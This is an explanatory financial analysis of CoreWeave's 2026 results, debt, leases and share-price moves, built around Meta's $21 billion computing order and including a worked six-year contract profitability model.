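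The change still affects how much prepayments protect CoreWeave. If the customers left and demanded refunds, refunding $1.9 billion would use nearly all the cash CoreWeave's operations produced in the third quarter. The backlog could fall by more than the refund, because CoreWeave would also lose payments the customers had agreed to make later.

CoreWeave has come to rely heavily on customer prepayments. According to Global Data Center Hub, deferred revenue added $2.1 billion to cash flow in the third quarter, more than the $1.975 billion that operations brought in overall, because a large increase in unpaid customer bills offset some of it. Of the roughly $9 billion in prepayments and deposits that CoreWeave expected over the following three months, more than $3 billion was for equipment already installed and running, so that part carries less risk of a refund.

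### The results for 2026

CoreWeave's revenue reached $3.661 billion in the third quarter, 168% more than a year earlier. The second-quarter figures below come from EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s Backlog Reaches About $104 Billion as Interest Expense Hits $640 Million* (2026).

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2,078 million | $2,575 million | $3,661 million |
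| Net interest expense | $536 million | $640 million | $846 million |
| Net loss | $740 million | $626 million | $709 million |
| Interest per dollar of revenue | 26 cents | 25 cents | 23 cents |
| Loss per dollar of revenue | 36 cents | 24 cents | 19 cents |

CoreWeave's operating income, its profit before interest and tax, was $207 million in the third quarter, after three quarterly operating losses in a row. After interest, it lost $639 million, and tax and other items added about $70 million to that loss. CoreWeave can owe tax while losing money because, under accounting rules, it can't take full credit for its losses until it is more likely to earn profits.

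CoreWeave prefers an adjusted operating income figure that excludes costs such as stock-based pay. Even that figure, $379 million, covers less than half of the interest.

CoreWeave expected contracts signed in the second quarter to have contribution margins (what remains after a contract's direct costs) 5 to 10 percentage points above those of recent quarters, according to Futurum Group's *CoreWeave Q2 FY 2026* (2026). Meta's orders probably can't match that improvement, because some of it came from higher prices and short-term contracts. Meta signed in March, just before the second quarter and before the price increases in July.

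CoreWeave raised its 2026 revenue forecast to $13.0–$13.3 billion, from $12.4–$13.2 billion in August. Revenue was $8.3 billion in the first nine months, so the new forecast implies $4.7–$5.0 billion in the fourth quarter. CoreWeave also raised the bottom of its capital expenditure forecast from $35 billion to $37 billion and kept the top at $39 billion.

CoreWeave will probably still make a loss in the fourth quarter. It expected interest of $1.05 billion to $1.15 billion, and its full-year forecast implies adjusted operating income of $747 million to $847 million. Interest would exceed that income by $200 million to $400 million, before share-based pay and tax.

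CoreWeave is using more cash than its losses indicate. Free cash flow was minus $4.7 billion in the first quarter, minus $5.7 billion in the second and minus $7.5 billion in the third, or about minus $17.9 billion in total. In the third quarter CoreWeave reported $14.5 billion of capital expenditure but paid $9.4 billion in cash for equipment. Much of the difference is probably equipment it had received and would pay for later, either directly or through supplier loans.

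### How much CoreWeave owes

CoreWeave's balance sheet showed $46.9 billion of debt at the end of September 2026, Global Data Center Hub reported. CoreWeave must repay about $47.5 billion, because the balance-sheet figure is reduced by discounts and fees that the company hasn't yet counted as interest. The common total of "about $47 billion" comes from these figures.

A debt total of about $43 billion also circulates, but its source is unclear. It is too high to be only the debt that lenders can collect from CoreWeave itself, which was $41.6 billion. It could be the full total minus about $4 billion of cash, or minus most of the financing from equipment makers and software vendors, which stood at $5.0 billion in March. The full total is the better comparison for the interest bill because CoreWeave pays interest on all of it.

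Management put the average cost of the debt at 7.9%. At that rate, interest on $46.9 billion is about $3.7 billion a year. One extra percentage point on all of it would add $469 million a year, more than twice the operating income for the third quarter. Higher rates wouldn't immediately make most existing debt more expensive, but CoreWeave has to keep borrowing and refinancing.

None of these totals includes rent, which CoreWeave owes almost as firmly as its debt. At the end of March, it had $17.0 billion of future payments on operating leases that had begun and $40.7 billion on leases that hadn't. Another 525 MW site will cost $18.7 billion to $19.6 billion over 16 years. The rent totals about $77 billion, compared with $98.8 billion of performance obligations at the end of March. The rent is spread over a much longer period than the customer contracts, so CoreWeave doesn't have to pay most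 of it from the current backlog, but it will need revenue from later customers to cover what the backlog doesn't.

### Why losses can grow with the backlog

A new contract adds to the backlog immediately, but interest and rent can start long before the customer's fees do. Depreciation starts when the machines go into service, at about the same time as the fees.

CoreWeave adds some of the interest it pays during construction to the cost of the equipment, then expenses it over several years as depreciation. In the first quarter of 2026, it added $97 million of interest this way. This accounting postpones part of the loss, but CoreWeave still has to pay the interest in cash right away.

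At the end of March, CoreWeave had $9.6 billion of construction in progress, almost a quarter of the original cost of everything it owned. It had spent or promised the money, but these assets weren't yet earning anything.

Costs also outgrew revenue for a time. The 10-Q shows how far they had risen in a year:

| First quarter | 2025 | 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $982 million | $2,078 million | 2.1 times |
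| Operating lease cost | $155 million | $388 million | 2.5 times |
| Depreciation and amortization | $443 million | $1,147 million | 2.6 times |
| Net interest expense | $264 million | $536 million | 2.0 times |

Nitin Agrawal, CoreWeave's finance chief, attributed this to timing. In Constellation Research's *CoreWeave Q2 stronger than expected, touts backlog* (2026), he said that costs come first, contracted revenue rises after delivery, and a project is meant to pay off its debt and then produce cash. CoreWeave's loss per dollar of revenue narrowed during 2026, which supports his explanation. But timing is a complete explanation only if each contract makes enough money over its full term.

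### One contract over six years

A simplified model of a contract the size of Meta's April deal illustrates the margin, but its results are not estimates of what CoreWeave will earn.

| Input | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | $3.5 billion a year | $21 billion spread evenly over six years |
| Equipment | $10.5 billion | Assumed: 275 MW, the middle of the 200–350 MW range, at $38 million per MW |
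| Running costs | $1.05 billion a year | Assumed: 30% of fees; CoreWeave spent 28% in 2025 and 34% in early 2026 |
| Depreciation | $1.75 billion a year | Equal amounts over six years, with no value left at the end |
| Interest | 6.3% | 90% of the money at the March loan's 5.9%, the rest at the April notes' 9.75% |
| Repayment | $1.75 billion a year | Assumed: equal amounts at the end of each year |

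Interest is $660 million in the first year, when CoreWeave owes the full $10.5 billion, and $110 million in the last. The first year's profit is therefore only about $40 million:

$3.5 billion − $1.05 billion − $1.75 billion − $0.66 billion = $0.04 billion

By the sixth year, the profit is about $590 million. Repayments equal depreciation in this model, so the profit is also the cash left over each year. A company that keeps adding such contracts will have many of them in their least profitable years. This is one way sound contracts can produce poor results for a while.

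For the delayed case, suppose CoreWeave has already bought the chips and started repaying the loan, and the contract still ends on the original date. Suppose also that half the running costs are rent, which CoreWeave owes during the delay. In the first quarter, its operating lease cost was equal to 54% of its cost of revenue. At the rent on the 525 MW site, 275 MW would cost about $0.6 billion a year, compared with $0.525 billion in the model.

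| Six-year totals, in billions | Fees | Running costs | Depreciation | Interest | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On time, 6.3% interest | $21.00 | $6.30 | $10.50 | $2.32 | $1.88 |
| Six months late | $19.25 | $6.04 | $10.50 | $2.32 | $0.40 |
| Interest two points higher | $21.00 | $6.30 | $10.50 | $3.05 | $1.15 |
| Both | $19.25 | $6.04 | $10.50 | $3.05 | −$0.34 |

A six-month delay would cut the profit by almost four-fifths, because CoreWeave would lose $1.75 billion in fees and save only about $260 million. An interest rate two percentage points higher would cut the profit by about two-fifths. That increase is realistic, since a similar mix of borrowing cost about 8.3% in late 2026.

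The delay costs CoreWeave much less if the customer accepts a later end date. CoreWeave would then collect all the fees but pay six more months of rent and, if repayments also moved back, about $330 million more interest. Its profit would be about $1.3 billion. In this example, profit is nearly $900 million higher if Meta's order form extends the end date than if it doesn't. The delay would also cost less if the building wasn't ready and CoreWeave hadn't yet paid for the chips.

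The model leaves out head-office, sales and research costs, which took about 17 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2026. The contract earns 20 cents per dollar before interest, so an average share of these costs would leave about 3 cents. CoreWeave's adjusted operating margin was 5.0% in the second quarter and 10.4% in the third, so the model's estimate is probably close, though it may be a little low. A new contract for a few large sites shouldn't add much to head-office costs, but CoreWeave's contracts still have to cover them.

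### What the chips are worth afterward

In the model, the equipment is worth nothing after six years. If it were still worth 10% of its original cost, CoreWeave would gain another $1.05 billion, more than half of the contract's profit. So whether contracts like Meta's are good business depends partly on how quickly GPUs lose value, which is disputed.

Skeptics think older chips lose their earning power quickly, because each new generation does more work with the same electricity. If so, companies that spread the cost of chips over about six years, as CoreWeave does, are reporting too little depreciation. CoreWeave had $26.6 billion of technology equipment at the end of March. Depreciation on that equipment would be about $4.4 billion a year over six years, or about $6.7 billion a year over four. The extra $2.2 billion a year would have eliminated its third-quarter operating profit.

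Assuming a shorter life for the equipment wouldn't change the cash CoreWeave receives while a contract lasts. The value of old chips matters sooner when a contract is short. After three years, $10.5 billion of equipment would still be on CoreWeave's books at $5.25 billion, and the company would need new customers to recover that amount.

Prices in 2026 supported CoreWeave's side of the argument. Management said that GPUs from Nvidia's Ampere and Hopper generations, introduced in 2020 and 2022, rented for 30% to 50% more in the third quarter than in the second. Some Ampere chips were by then about as old as Meta's will be when its orders end. Global Data Center Hub considered this evidence against the skeptics, if it holds up, but cautioned that it came from comments on a call, not a published price index. It also expected scarcity prices to end once supply catches up. Rental prices during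 a shortage show that old chips can still do useful work, but are little guide to what those chips would rent for in a normal market.

CoreWeave will need that income because its buildings outlast its contracts. Its operating leases had an average of 11 years left in March. If the model's building has a 15-year lease, CoreWeave will owe another nine years of rent after the customer leaves:

$0.525 billion × 9 = about $4.7 billion

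That is two and a half times the profit from the whole contract. CoreWeave would have to rent out the old machines for at least 30% of the original fee to cover all its running costs.

| New rent, as a share of the original fee | CoreWeave's yearly result |
|---|---|
| 50% | $0.70 billion profit |
| 30% | Break-even |
| 20% | $0.35 billion loss |
| Machines switched off | $0.53 billion loss |

At 20%, CoreWeave would lose money, but less than if it switched the machines off, because it has to pay the rent either way.

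A long lease could also be valuable. If buildings with electricity are still scarce in 2032, CoreWeave could replace the old racks and charge much more for the same site. Scarce power would then shorten the useful life of the old chips, because newer ones could make better use of the space and electricity. But CoreWeave would have to buy billions of dollars of new equipment, and its lenders would probably want another long contract first.

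## How investors judged the deal from April to December 2026

CoreWeave's shares closed at $88.90 on April 8, 2026, the day before the company announced Meta's $21 billion order, and at $47.94 on December 4. In between, they rose by more than half and then lost over two-thirds of their peak value. The prices up to May in this table come from Stoculator's *CoreWeave, Inc. Class A Common Stock (CRWV) NASDAQ*. The November prices are approximate and were calculated from percentage changes in news reports.

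| Date in 2026 | Share price | Change since April 8 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 8 | $88.90 | | Last close before the announcement |
| April 9 | $92.00 | +3% | Meta's order and the sale of notes |
| April 10 | $102.00 | +15% | Contract with Anthropic |
| May 6 | $137.98 | +55% | Highest close of the year |
| May 8 | $114.15 | +28% | First day of trading after first-quarter results |
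| July 1 | | | Shares fall 10.8% on Meta's plan to sell computing |
| September 28 | about $85 | −4% | Last days before the autumn sell-off |
| November 5 | about $43.50 (low) | −51% | Nasdaq Composite falls 5.5% |
| November 11 | about $61 | −31% | Day after third-quarter results |
| November 20 | $39.51 (low) | −56% | AI infrastructure shares fall together |
| December 3 | $54.62 | −39% | Strong demand for the Meta-backed loan |
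| December 4 | $47.94 | −46% | AI shares fall again |

### The day of the announcement

CoreWeave's shares were up 3.4% and Meta's were up 2.1% before the market opened on April 9, Reuters reported. CoreWeave's gain exceeded 8% at one point, according to Stocktwits' *CRWV Stock Reverses Gains After Expanded $21B Deal With Meta*, but it disappeared as investors considered the note sale CoreWeave announced the same day. By 10:21 a.m. the shares were down 0.5%, Martin (2026) reported in *CoreWeave Doubles Down on Meta, Data Center Partnership*. They were down as much as 4.6% that day but closed at $92.00, up 3.5%. Meta closed at $628.39, up 2.6%.

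The convertible notes probably explain part of the dip, since they could dilute existing shareholders. Many buyers of convertibles also short the company's shares, borrowing and selling them to protect themselves if the price falls. CoreWeave's capped call may have pushed the price up. According to Rallies' *CoreWeave jumps as Meta $21B expansion and Anthropic deal lift AI-demand outlook* (2026), the banks on the other side of the capped call might buy shares as a hedge around the time CoreWeave set the terms of the notes.

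The wider market also helped. Share prices turned upward shortly before midday on news that Israel would open talks with Lebanon, according to Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026). The S&P 500 index of large US companies finished 0.6% higher, an index of chip stocks gained 2.1%, and Amazon rose 5.6%. Not all AI companies gained, and Applied Digital, CoreWeave's landlord in North Dakota, fell 8% after reporting a larger loss, according to Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as Middle East peace talks lift sentiment* (2026).

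CoreWeave's beta gives a rough way to remove the market's effect. Beta is the average percentage by which a share moves when the market moves 1%. In May 2026, ChartExchange put CoreWeave's at about 2.8 over one year and 3.3 over six months:

0.62% × 2.8 to 3.3 = about 1.7% to 2%

That leaves roughly 1.5 percentage points for everything else, including the Meta order and the notes. If the notes pushed the shares down, the order must have pushed them up by more than 1.5 points, but nobody can measure the two effects separately.

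Meta's gain had even less to do with the order. Meta has about 2.5 billion shares, so a rise of $16 a share added around $40 billion to its market value, nearly twice the value of the $21 billion order. QOSHE's *Meta Stock Climbs 2.5%* (2026) attributed the gain to the ceasefire in Iran and the launch of Muse Spark, a new Meta AI model.

### Why one contract is hard to see in a share price

A 3.5% rise was ordinary for CoreWeave's shares, which moved by more than 3% on about 60% of trading days between March 2025 and May 2026, according to TickerLeague's *CoreWeave (CRWV) — Daily Price Character*. The standard deviation of the daily change was 7.3%.

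Even if investors had judged the contract perfectly, the effect on CoreWeave's share price would have been hard to distinguish from an ordinary daily move. In the earlier model of a contract this size, CoreWeave made a profit of about $1.9 billion over six years, before head-office costs, if it delivered on time. Its market value on April 8 was around $48 billion. If investors had expected that profit and counted it in full at once, the shares would have risen about 4%, less than their average gain of 5.9% on days when they rose.

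Some investors had also expected an order. CoreWeave had disclosed Meta's option in September 2025, and the $8.5 billion loan backed by Meta's contracts became public on March 31. The shares rose 12% that day and 29% between March 30 and April 8. The ceasefire accounts for some of the increase, but the price before April 9 also reflected whatever investors had guessed about Meta.

Trading volume is better evidence that the news mattered to investors. They traded about 65 million CoreWeave shares on April 9, roughly two and a half times the recent average, according to The Motley Fool's *Stock Market Today, April 9* (2026). But volume doesn't show whether investors approved of the deal, since every trade has a buyer and a seller, and some of the sales were probably hedges for the convertible notes.

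### From Anthropic to the May peak

On April 10, the AI company Anthropic agreed to rent capacity from CoreWeave for several years. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Will Use CoreWeave’s AI Capacity to Power Claude* (2026) reported that Michael Intrator called it a "multibillion-dollar contract". CoreWeave's shares rose 10.9% to $102.00, while the S&P 500 fell 0.1%, according to finanzen.at's *Stock Market Today, April 10* (2026).

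CoreWeave's shares rose three times as much after the Anthropic contract as after Meta's order, even though the companies gave no price for the Anthropic contract. The new customer reduced CoreWeave's dependence on Microsoft and Meta, and the wider market was not rising that day. But CoreWeave had also finished setting the terms of its notes by then, so investors who had held back on April 9 may have bought the next day. It is therefore safer to consider the two days together, when the shares rose 15% as CoreWeave announced two large contracts and raised a lot of money.

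CoreWeave's shares kept rising as Jane Street's order and investment followed, and reached their highest close of the year, $137.98, on May 6. The rise ended when CoreWeave reported its first-quarter results. SiliconANGLE's *CoreWeave ups its spending forecast as revenue guidance falls short* (2026) reported that the company's revenue was $2.08 billion, more than the $1.97 billion Wall Street expected, but that its adjusted loss was $1.12 a share instead of the expected 90 cents. CoreWeave's revenue forecast for the next quarter was also disappointing, and the company raised its spending forecast for the year. The shares fell 11.4% the next day, according to The Motley Fool's *Why CoreWeave Stock Plummeted Today* (2026).

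Investors had stopped treating higher revenue as good news in itself. This matters for Meta's order because it adds to CoreWeave's spending before it adds to CoreWeave's revenue.

### Meta's cloud plan and the autumn sell-off

The 10.8% fall in CoreWeave's shares on July 1 was the share-price reaction most closely tied to Meta. Bloomberg's report on Meta's cloud plan didn't change the existing orders, but it made renewals in 2031 and 2032 look less likely and suggested that CoreWeave could face more competition for other customers before then.

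CoreWeave's shares jumped as much as 16% in after-hours trading in August, when the company reported a backlog of $104 billion, according to a headline linked in 每日经济新闻's *CoreWeave跌幅一度达10%，跌破40美元的IPO发行价* (2026). In late September they still traded near their April 8 price.

Then investors turned against AI shares in general. On November 5 the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%. Reuters linked the sell-off to worries about financing and returns on AI spending, and to fears that the Democrats' election victory might slow data center construction. Thoelcke (2026), in *AI Cloud Crash Puts CoreWeave and Nebius on Sale*, calculated that CoreWeave and Nebius had both lost about half their value in a month.

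CoreWeave's third-quarter results on November 10 brought a short recovery in its share price. The company raised its revenue forecast and said it would stop selling unsecured debt at current yields. Its shares closed near $61 on November 11, up from about $46 on November 6. On the morning of November 12 they were down 16.8%, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Trading Snapshot Shows 16.8% Stock Loss at $50.75* (2026), and they closed at $53.13 on November 13.

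CoreWeave's shares did worse the following week. FinanzNachrichten.de's *CoreWeave-Aktie nach -24%* (2026) described a fall from $53.13 to around $40, their 2025 IPO price. On November 20 they reached a one-year low of $39.51, about 71% below the May peak. 24/7 Wall St.'s *CoreWeave Falls to a One-Year Low as AI Infrastructure Sells Off* (2026) reported that two competitors, IREN and Cipher Digital, lost 18% and 16% that day, and that Applied Digital lost nearly 18%.

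Those companies have different customers and contracts, so doubts about Meta's order can't explain why they all fell together. The general market can't explain all of CoreWeave's decline since spring either. The S&P 500 closed about 2% higher on November 20 than on April 9, while CoreWeave's low on November 20 was 57% below its April 9 close. Investors had become much more pessimistic about companies that borrow to build AI data centers, and CoreWeave is one of the largest.

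The number of CoreWeave shares sold short rose from about 61 million in April, by Martin's figures, to 74 million in November, according to Equibles' *CRWV · CoreWeave, Inc*. Some of the short sellers were presumably hedging the $8.2 billion of convertible notes that CoreWeave sold in 2026, so the increase overstates investors' pessimism.

The shares stayed volatile into December. Finanzen.net's *CoreWeave-Aktie erneut im Ausverkauf* (2026) described another sell-off on November 25 despite the company's strong growth. Two days later, the shares were up nearly 8% before the market opened but later traded down more than 2%, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Shares Reverse Earlier Advance, Fall More Than 2%* (2026). By December 3 they had recovered to $54.62, still 24% below their price at the start of the year. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Falls 12.23% as AI-Linked Shares Retreat Alongside Major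 Indexes* (2026) reported that they fell 12.2% on December 4, when the Nasdaq fell 2.4%, Arm 10% and Oracle 9%.

### Is the Meta order part of a bubble?

In a bubble, people keep paying for assets because they expect others to do the same, until it becomes clear that the assets can't earn enough to justify the price. A bubble in AI spending could hurt CoreWeave even if Meta paid every bill, because CoreWeave has many other contracts and will still own the machines after Meta's orders end.

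One reason for suspicion is that suppliers, customers and investors finance one another, which can make demand look stronger than it is. Nvidia bought another $2 billion of CoreWeave's shares early in 2026, and CoreWeave committed to using various Nvidia products, according to *CoreWeave stock sinks 10% on weak revenue guidance, increased spending forecast* (2026). Nvidia has also agreed to rent capacity that CoreWeave can't sell, and Jane Street is both a customer and a shareholder.

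Meta's order does not fit this pattern well. Nvidia's $2 billion covers only about 5% of CoreWeave's planned capital expenditure for 2026, and Meta earns nearly all its money from advertisers. The concern applies better to OpenAI, which needs outside investors to cover its losses.

The argument about debt is stronger. In October, George Schultze, who invests in troubled companies, used CoreWeave as his main example of too much borrowing. 中财网's *Meta合同支撑CoreWeave 45亿贷款测试AI融资能力* (2026) reported that operating income in the third quarter was far too small to cover interest. Analysts expected CoreWeave to spend about $46 billion in 2027 and to use over $27 billion more cash than it brought in, 金融界 reported. CoreWeave would therefore have to raise roughly its December 4 market value of $26.7 billion in new money within a year.

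CoreWeave's defenders reply that it sells most of its capacity before building it, so new debt comes with a customer who has promised to pay. This addresses the fear of empty data centers well, at least for the next few years, but does less to address the fear of low profits, since a contract can fill a data center for six years and still leave little profit after interest. Meta's order looks like an example, because a six-month delay removes most of the profit in the earlier model.

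Customers can also build their own data centers or resell capacity they don't need. The investors who sold CoreWeave's shares in July were reacting to this possibility. It matters for the Meta order mainly after the contract ends in 2032.

Nobody has shown that the returns on AI spending will justify its scale. The Next Web (2026) blamed this doubt for an earlier fall in CoreWeave's shares, from a record $187 in mid-2025 to about $65 late that year. Meta doesn't report separate revenue from its Muse models, so outsiders can't tell whether the models earn back what they cost. If they didn't, Meta would bear the first loss because it owes the fees either way, and CoreWeave would be hurt later, when it tried to rent out the same machines again.

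The high rental prices of late 2026 are CoreWeave's best evidence that it could do so. The company has already repaid the loans on its oldest chips. According to Equibles, management estimated on the November earnings call that renewing contracts for these chips could add nearly $4 billion of yearly revenue from 2027 renewals, or nearly $10 billion including those in 2028. CoreWeave would need no extra capital expenditure. The larger figure is more than twice the company's yearly interest bill at its September debt level. But the estimate assumes that customers will still pay high prices one or two years from now, when Meta, CoreWeave and many others will have opened far more capacity.

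Investors placed orders for more than $10 billion of the $4.35 billion December loan. This demand is often cited as another answer to doubts about the deal, but it doesn't prove much by itself, because investors also lend eagerly in bubbles. Many were willing to buy mortgage debt from banks in 2006. The loan's terms are more reassuring, since the lenders required collateral and gradual repayment and charged a wider margin than in March.

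### What the analysts concluded

In April, Morningstar estimated CoreWeave's value at $97 a share and considered the stock fairly valued after its rise, Estrada reported. Morningstar analyst Luke Yang thought creditors were becoming more comfortable with neoclouds and that financing "should not be a bottleneck" for their growth. He expected more neoclouds to get investment-grade loans backed by customers with good credit.

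CoreWeave got another such loan in December, as Yang had forecast. But financing has constrained the company more than he expected, since the yield on its unsecured notes nearly doubled between April and November. Yang had also warned that slightly higher interest rates could ruin a company with so much debt, and $97 was reasonable only if that didn't happen.

Other analysts disagreed widely about the shares. Their targets, meaning the prices they expected in a year's time, averaged $141.58 in late September and ranged from $39 to $317, according to Investing.com's *CoreWeave Inc (CRWV)*. CoreWeave's debt explains much of this eightfold range. The company had $46.9 billion of debt and about 556 million shares:

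| Target price | Value of the shares | Value of the shares plus debt |
|---|---|---|
| $39 | $21.7 billion | $68.6 billion |
| $317 | $176.3 billion | $223.2 billion |

The most optimistic analyst thus valued the whole business at only just over three times as much as the most pessimistic one. Lenders have the first claim on that value, so a moderate difference in what analysts think the business is worth leads to a proportionally much larger difference in what they think the shares are worth.

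By December 1, analysts' average price target was about $106 and their typical recommendation was a "moderate buy", 中财网 reported. That target was more than twice the share price on December 4, but it deserves some caution because analysts often cut their targets only after a price has fallen. The two averages also come from different websites and may not include the same analysts.

The harshest judgment came just after CoreWeave reported that its revenue had grown 168% in a year. One analyst called the company "a structurally challenged business", Dina reported, which implies that growth alone won't solve its problems. Three weeks earlier, Goldman Sachs had upgraded the shares because it expected cheaper borrowing and higher income from CoreWeave's equipment than other investors did. The two sides disagree mainly about CoreWeave's future borrowing costs and the price of computing, and neither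 case depends on Meta failing to pay.

### Why lenders and shareholders reached different verdicts

Lenders financing the Meta contract need only enough of Meta's fees to be repaid with interest. Shareholders own what remains after CoreWeave has paid everyone else, on this contract and all its others. The same facts can therefore be good enough for lenders but bad for shareholders.

Suppose that, in the earlier model of a $21 billion contract, CoreWeave delivers six months late and pays two percentage points more interest. The customer would pay $19.25 billion in fees, leaving $13.2 billion after running costs. If lenders financed 90% of the $10.5 billion of equipment, CoreWeave would owe them $9.45 billion plus up to $3.05 billion in interest, for a total of up to $12.5 billion. The $13.2 billion would cover the debt and interest over the full term, though a delay could still cause a missed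 payment early on. CoreWeave would lose about $0.3 billion instead of making the expected $1.9 billion profit.

Shareholders can gain much more than these lenders if rental prices are higher after 2032. CoreWeave will have repaid the lenders by then, so they would receive none of the extra income, most of which would go to shareholders. Shareholders also bear most of the risk that prices will be low, along with the cost of head-office staff, long building leases and new debt for other projects.

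CoreWeave's debt makes its share price more sensitive to changes in what investors think the business is worth. At the December 4 price, its shares and debt added up to about $73.6 billion. If investors decided that the business was worth 10% less and the debt kept its full value, the shares would lose the whole $7.4 billion, a fall of about 28%.

On December 7, the shares fell another 5.5% to $45.31 in early trading after CoreWeave announced its $3 billion sale of shares and warrants to Jane Street, according to dpa-AFX's *AKTIE IM FOKUS* (2026). Lenders had reason to welcome the sale because it strengthened CoreWeave's finances without adding to its debt.
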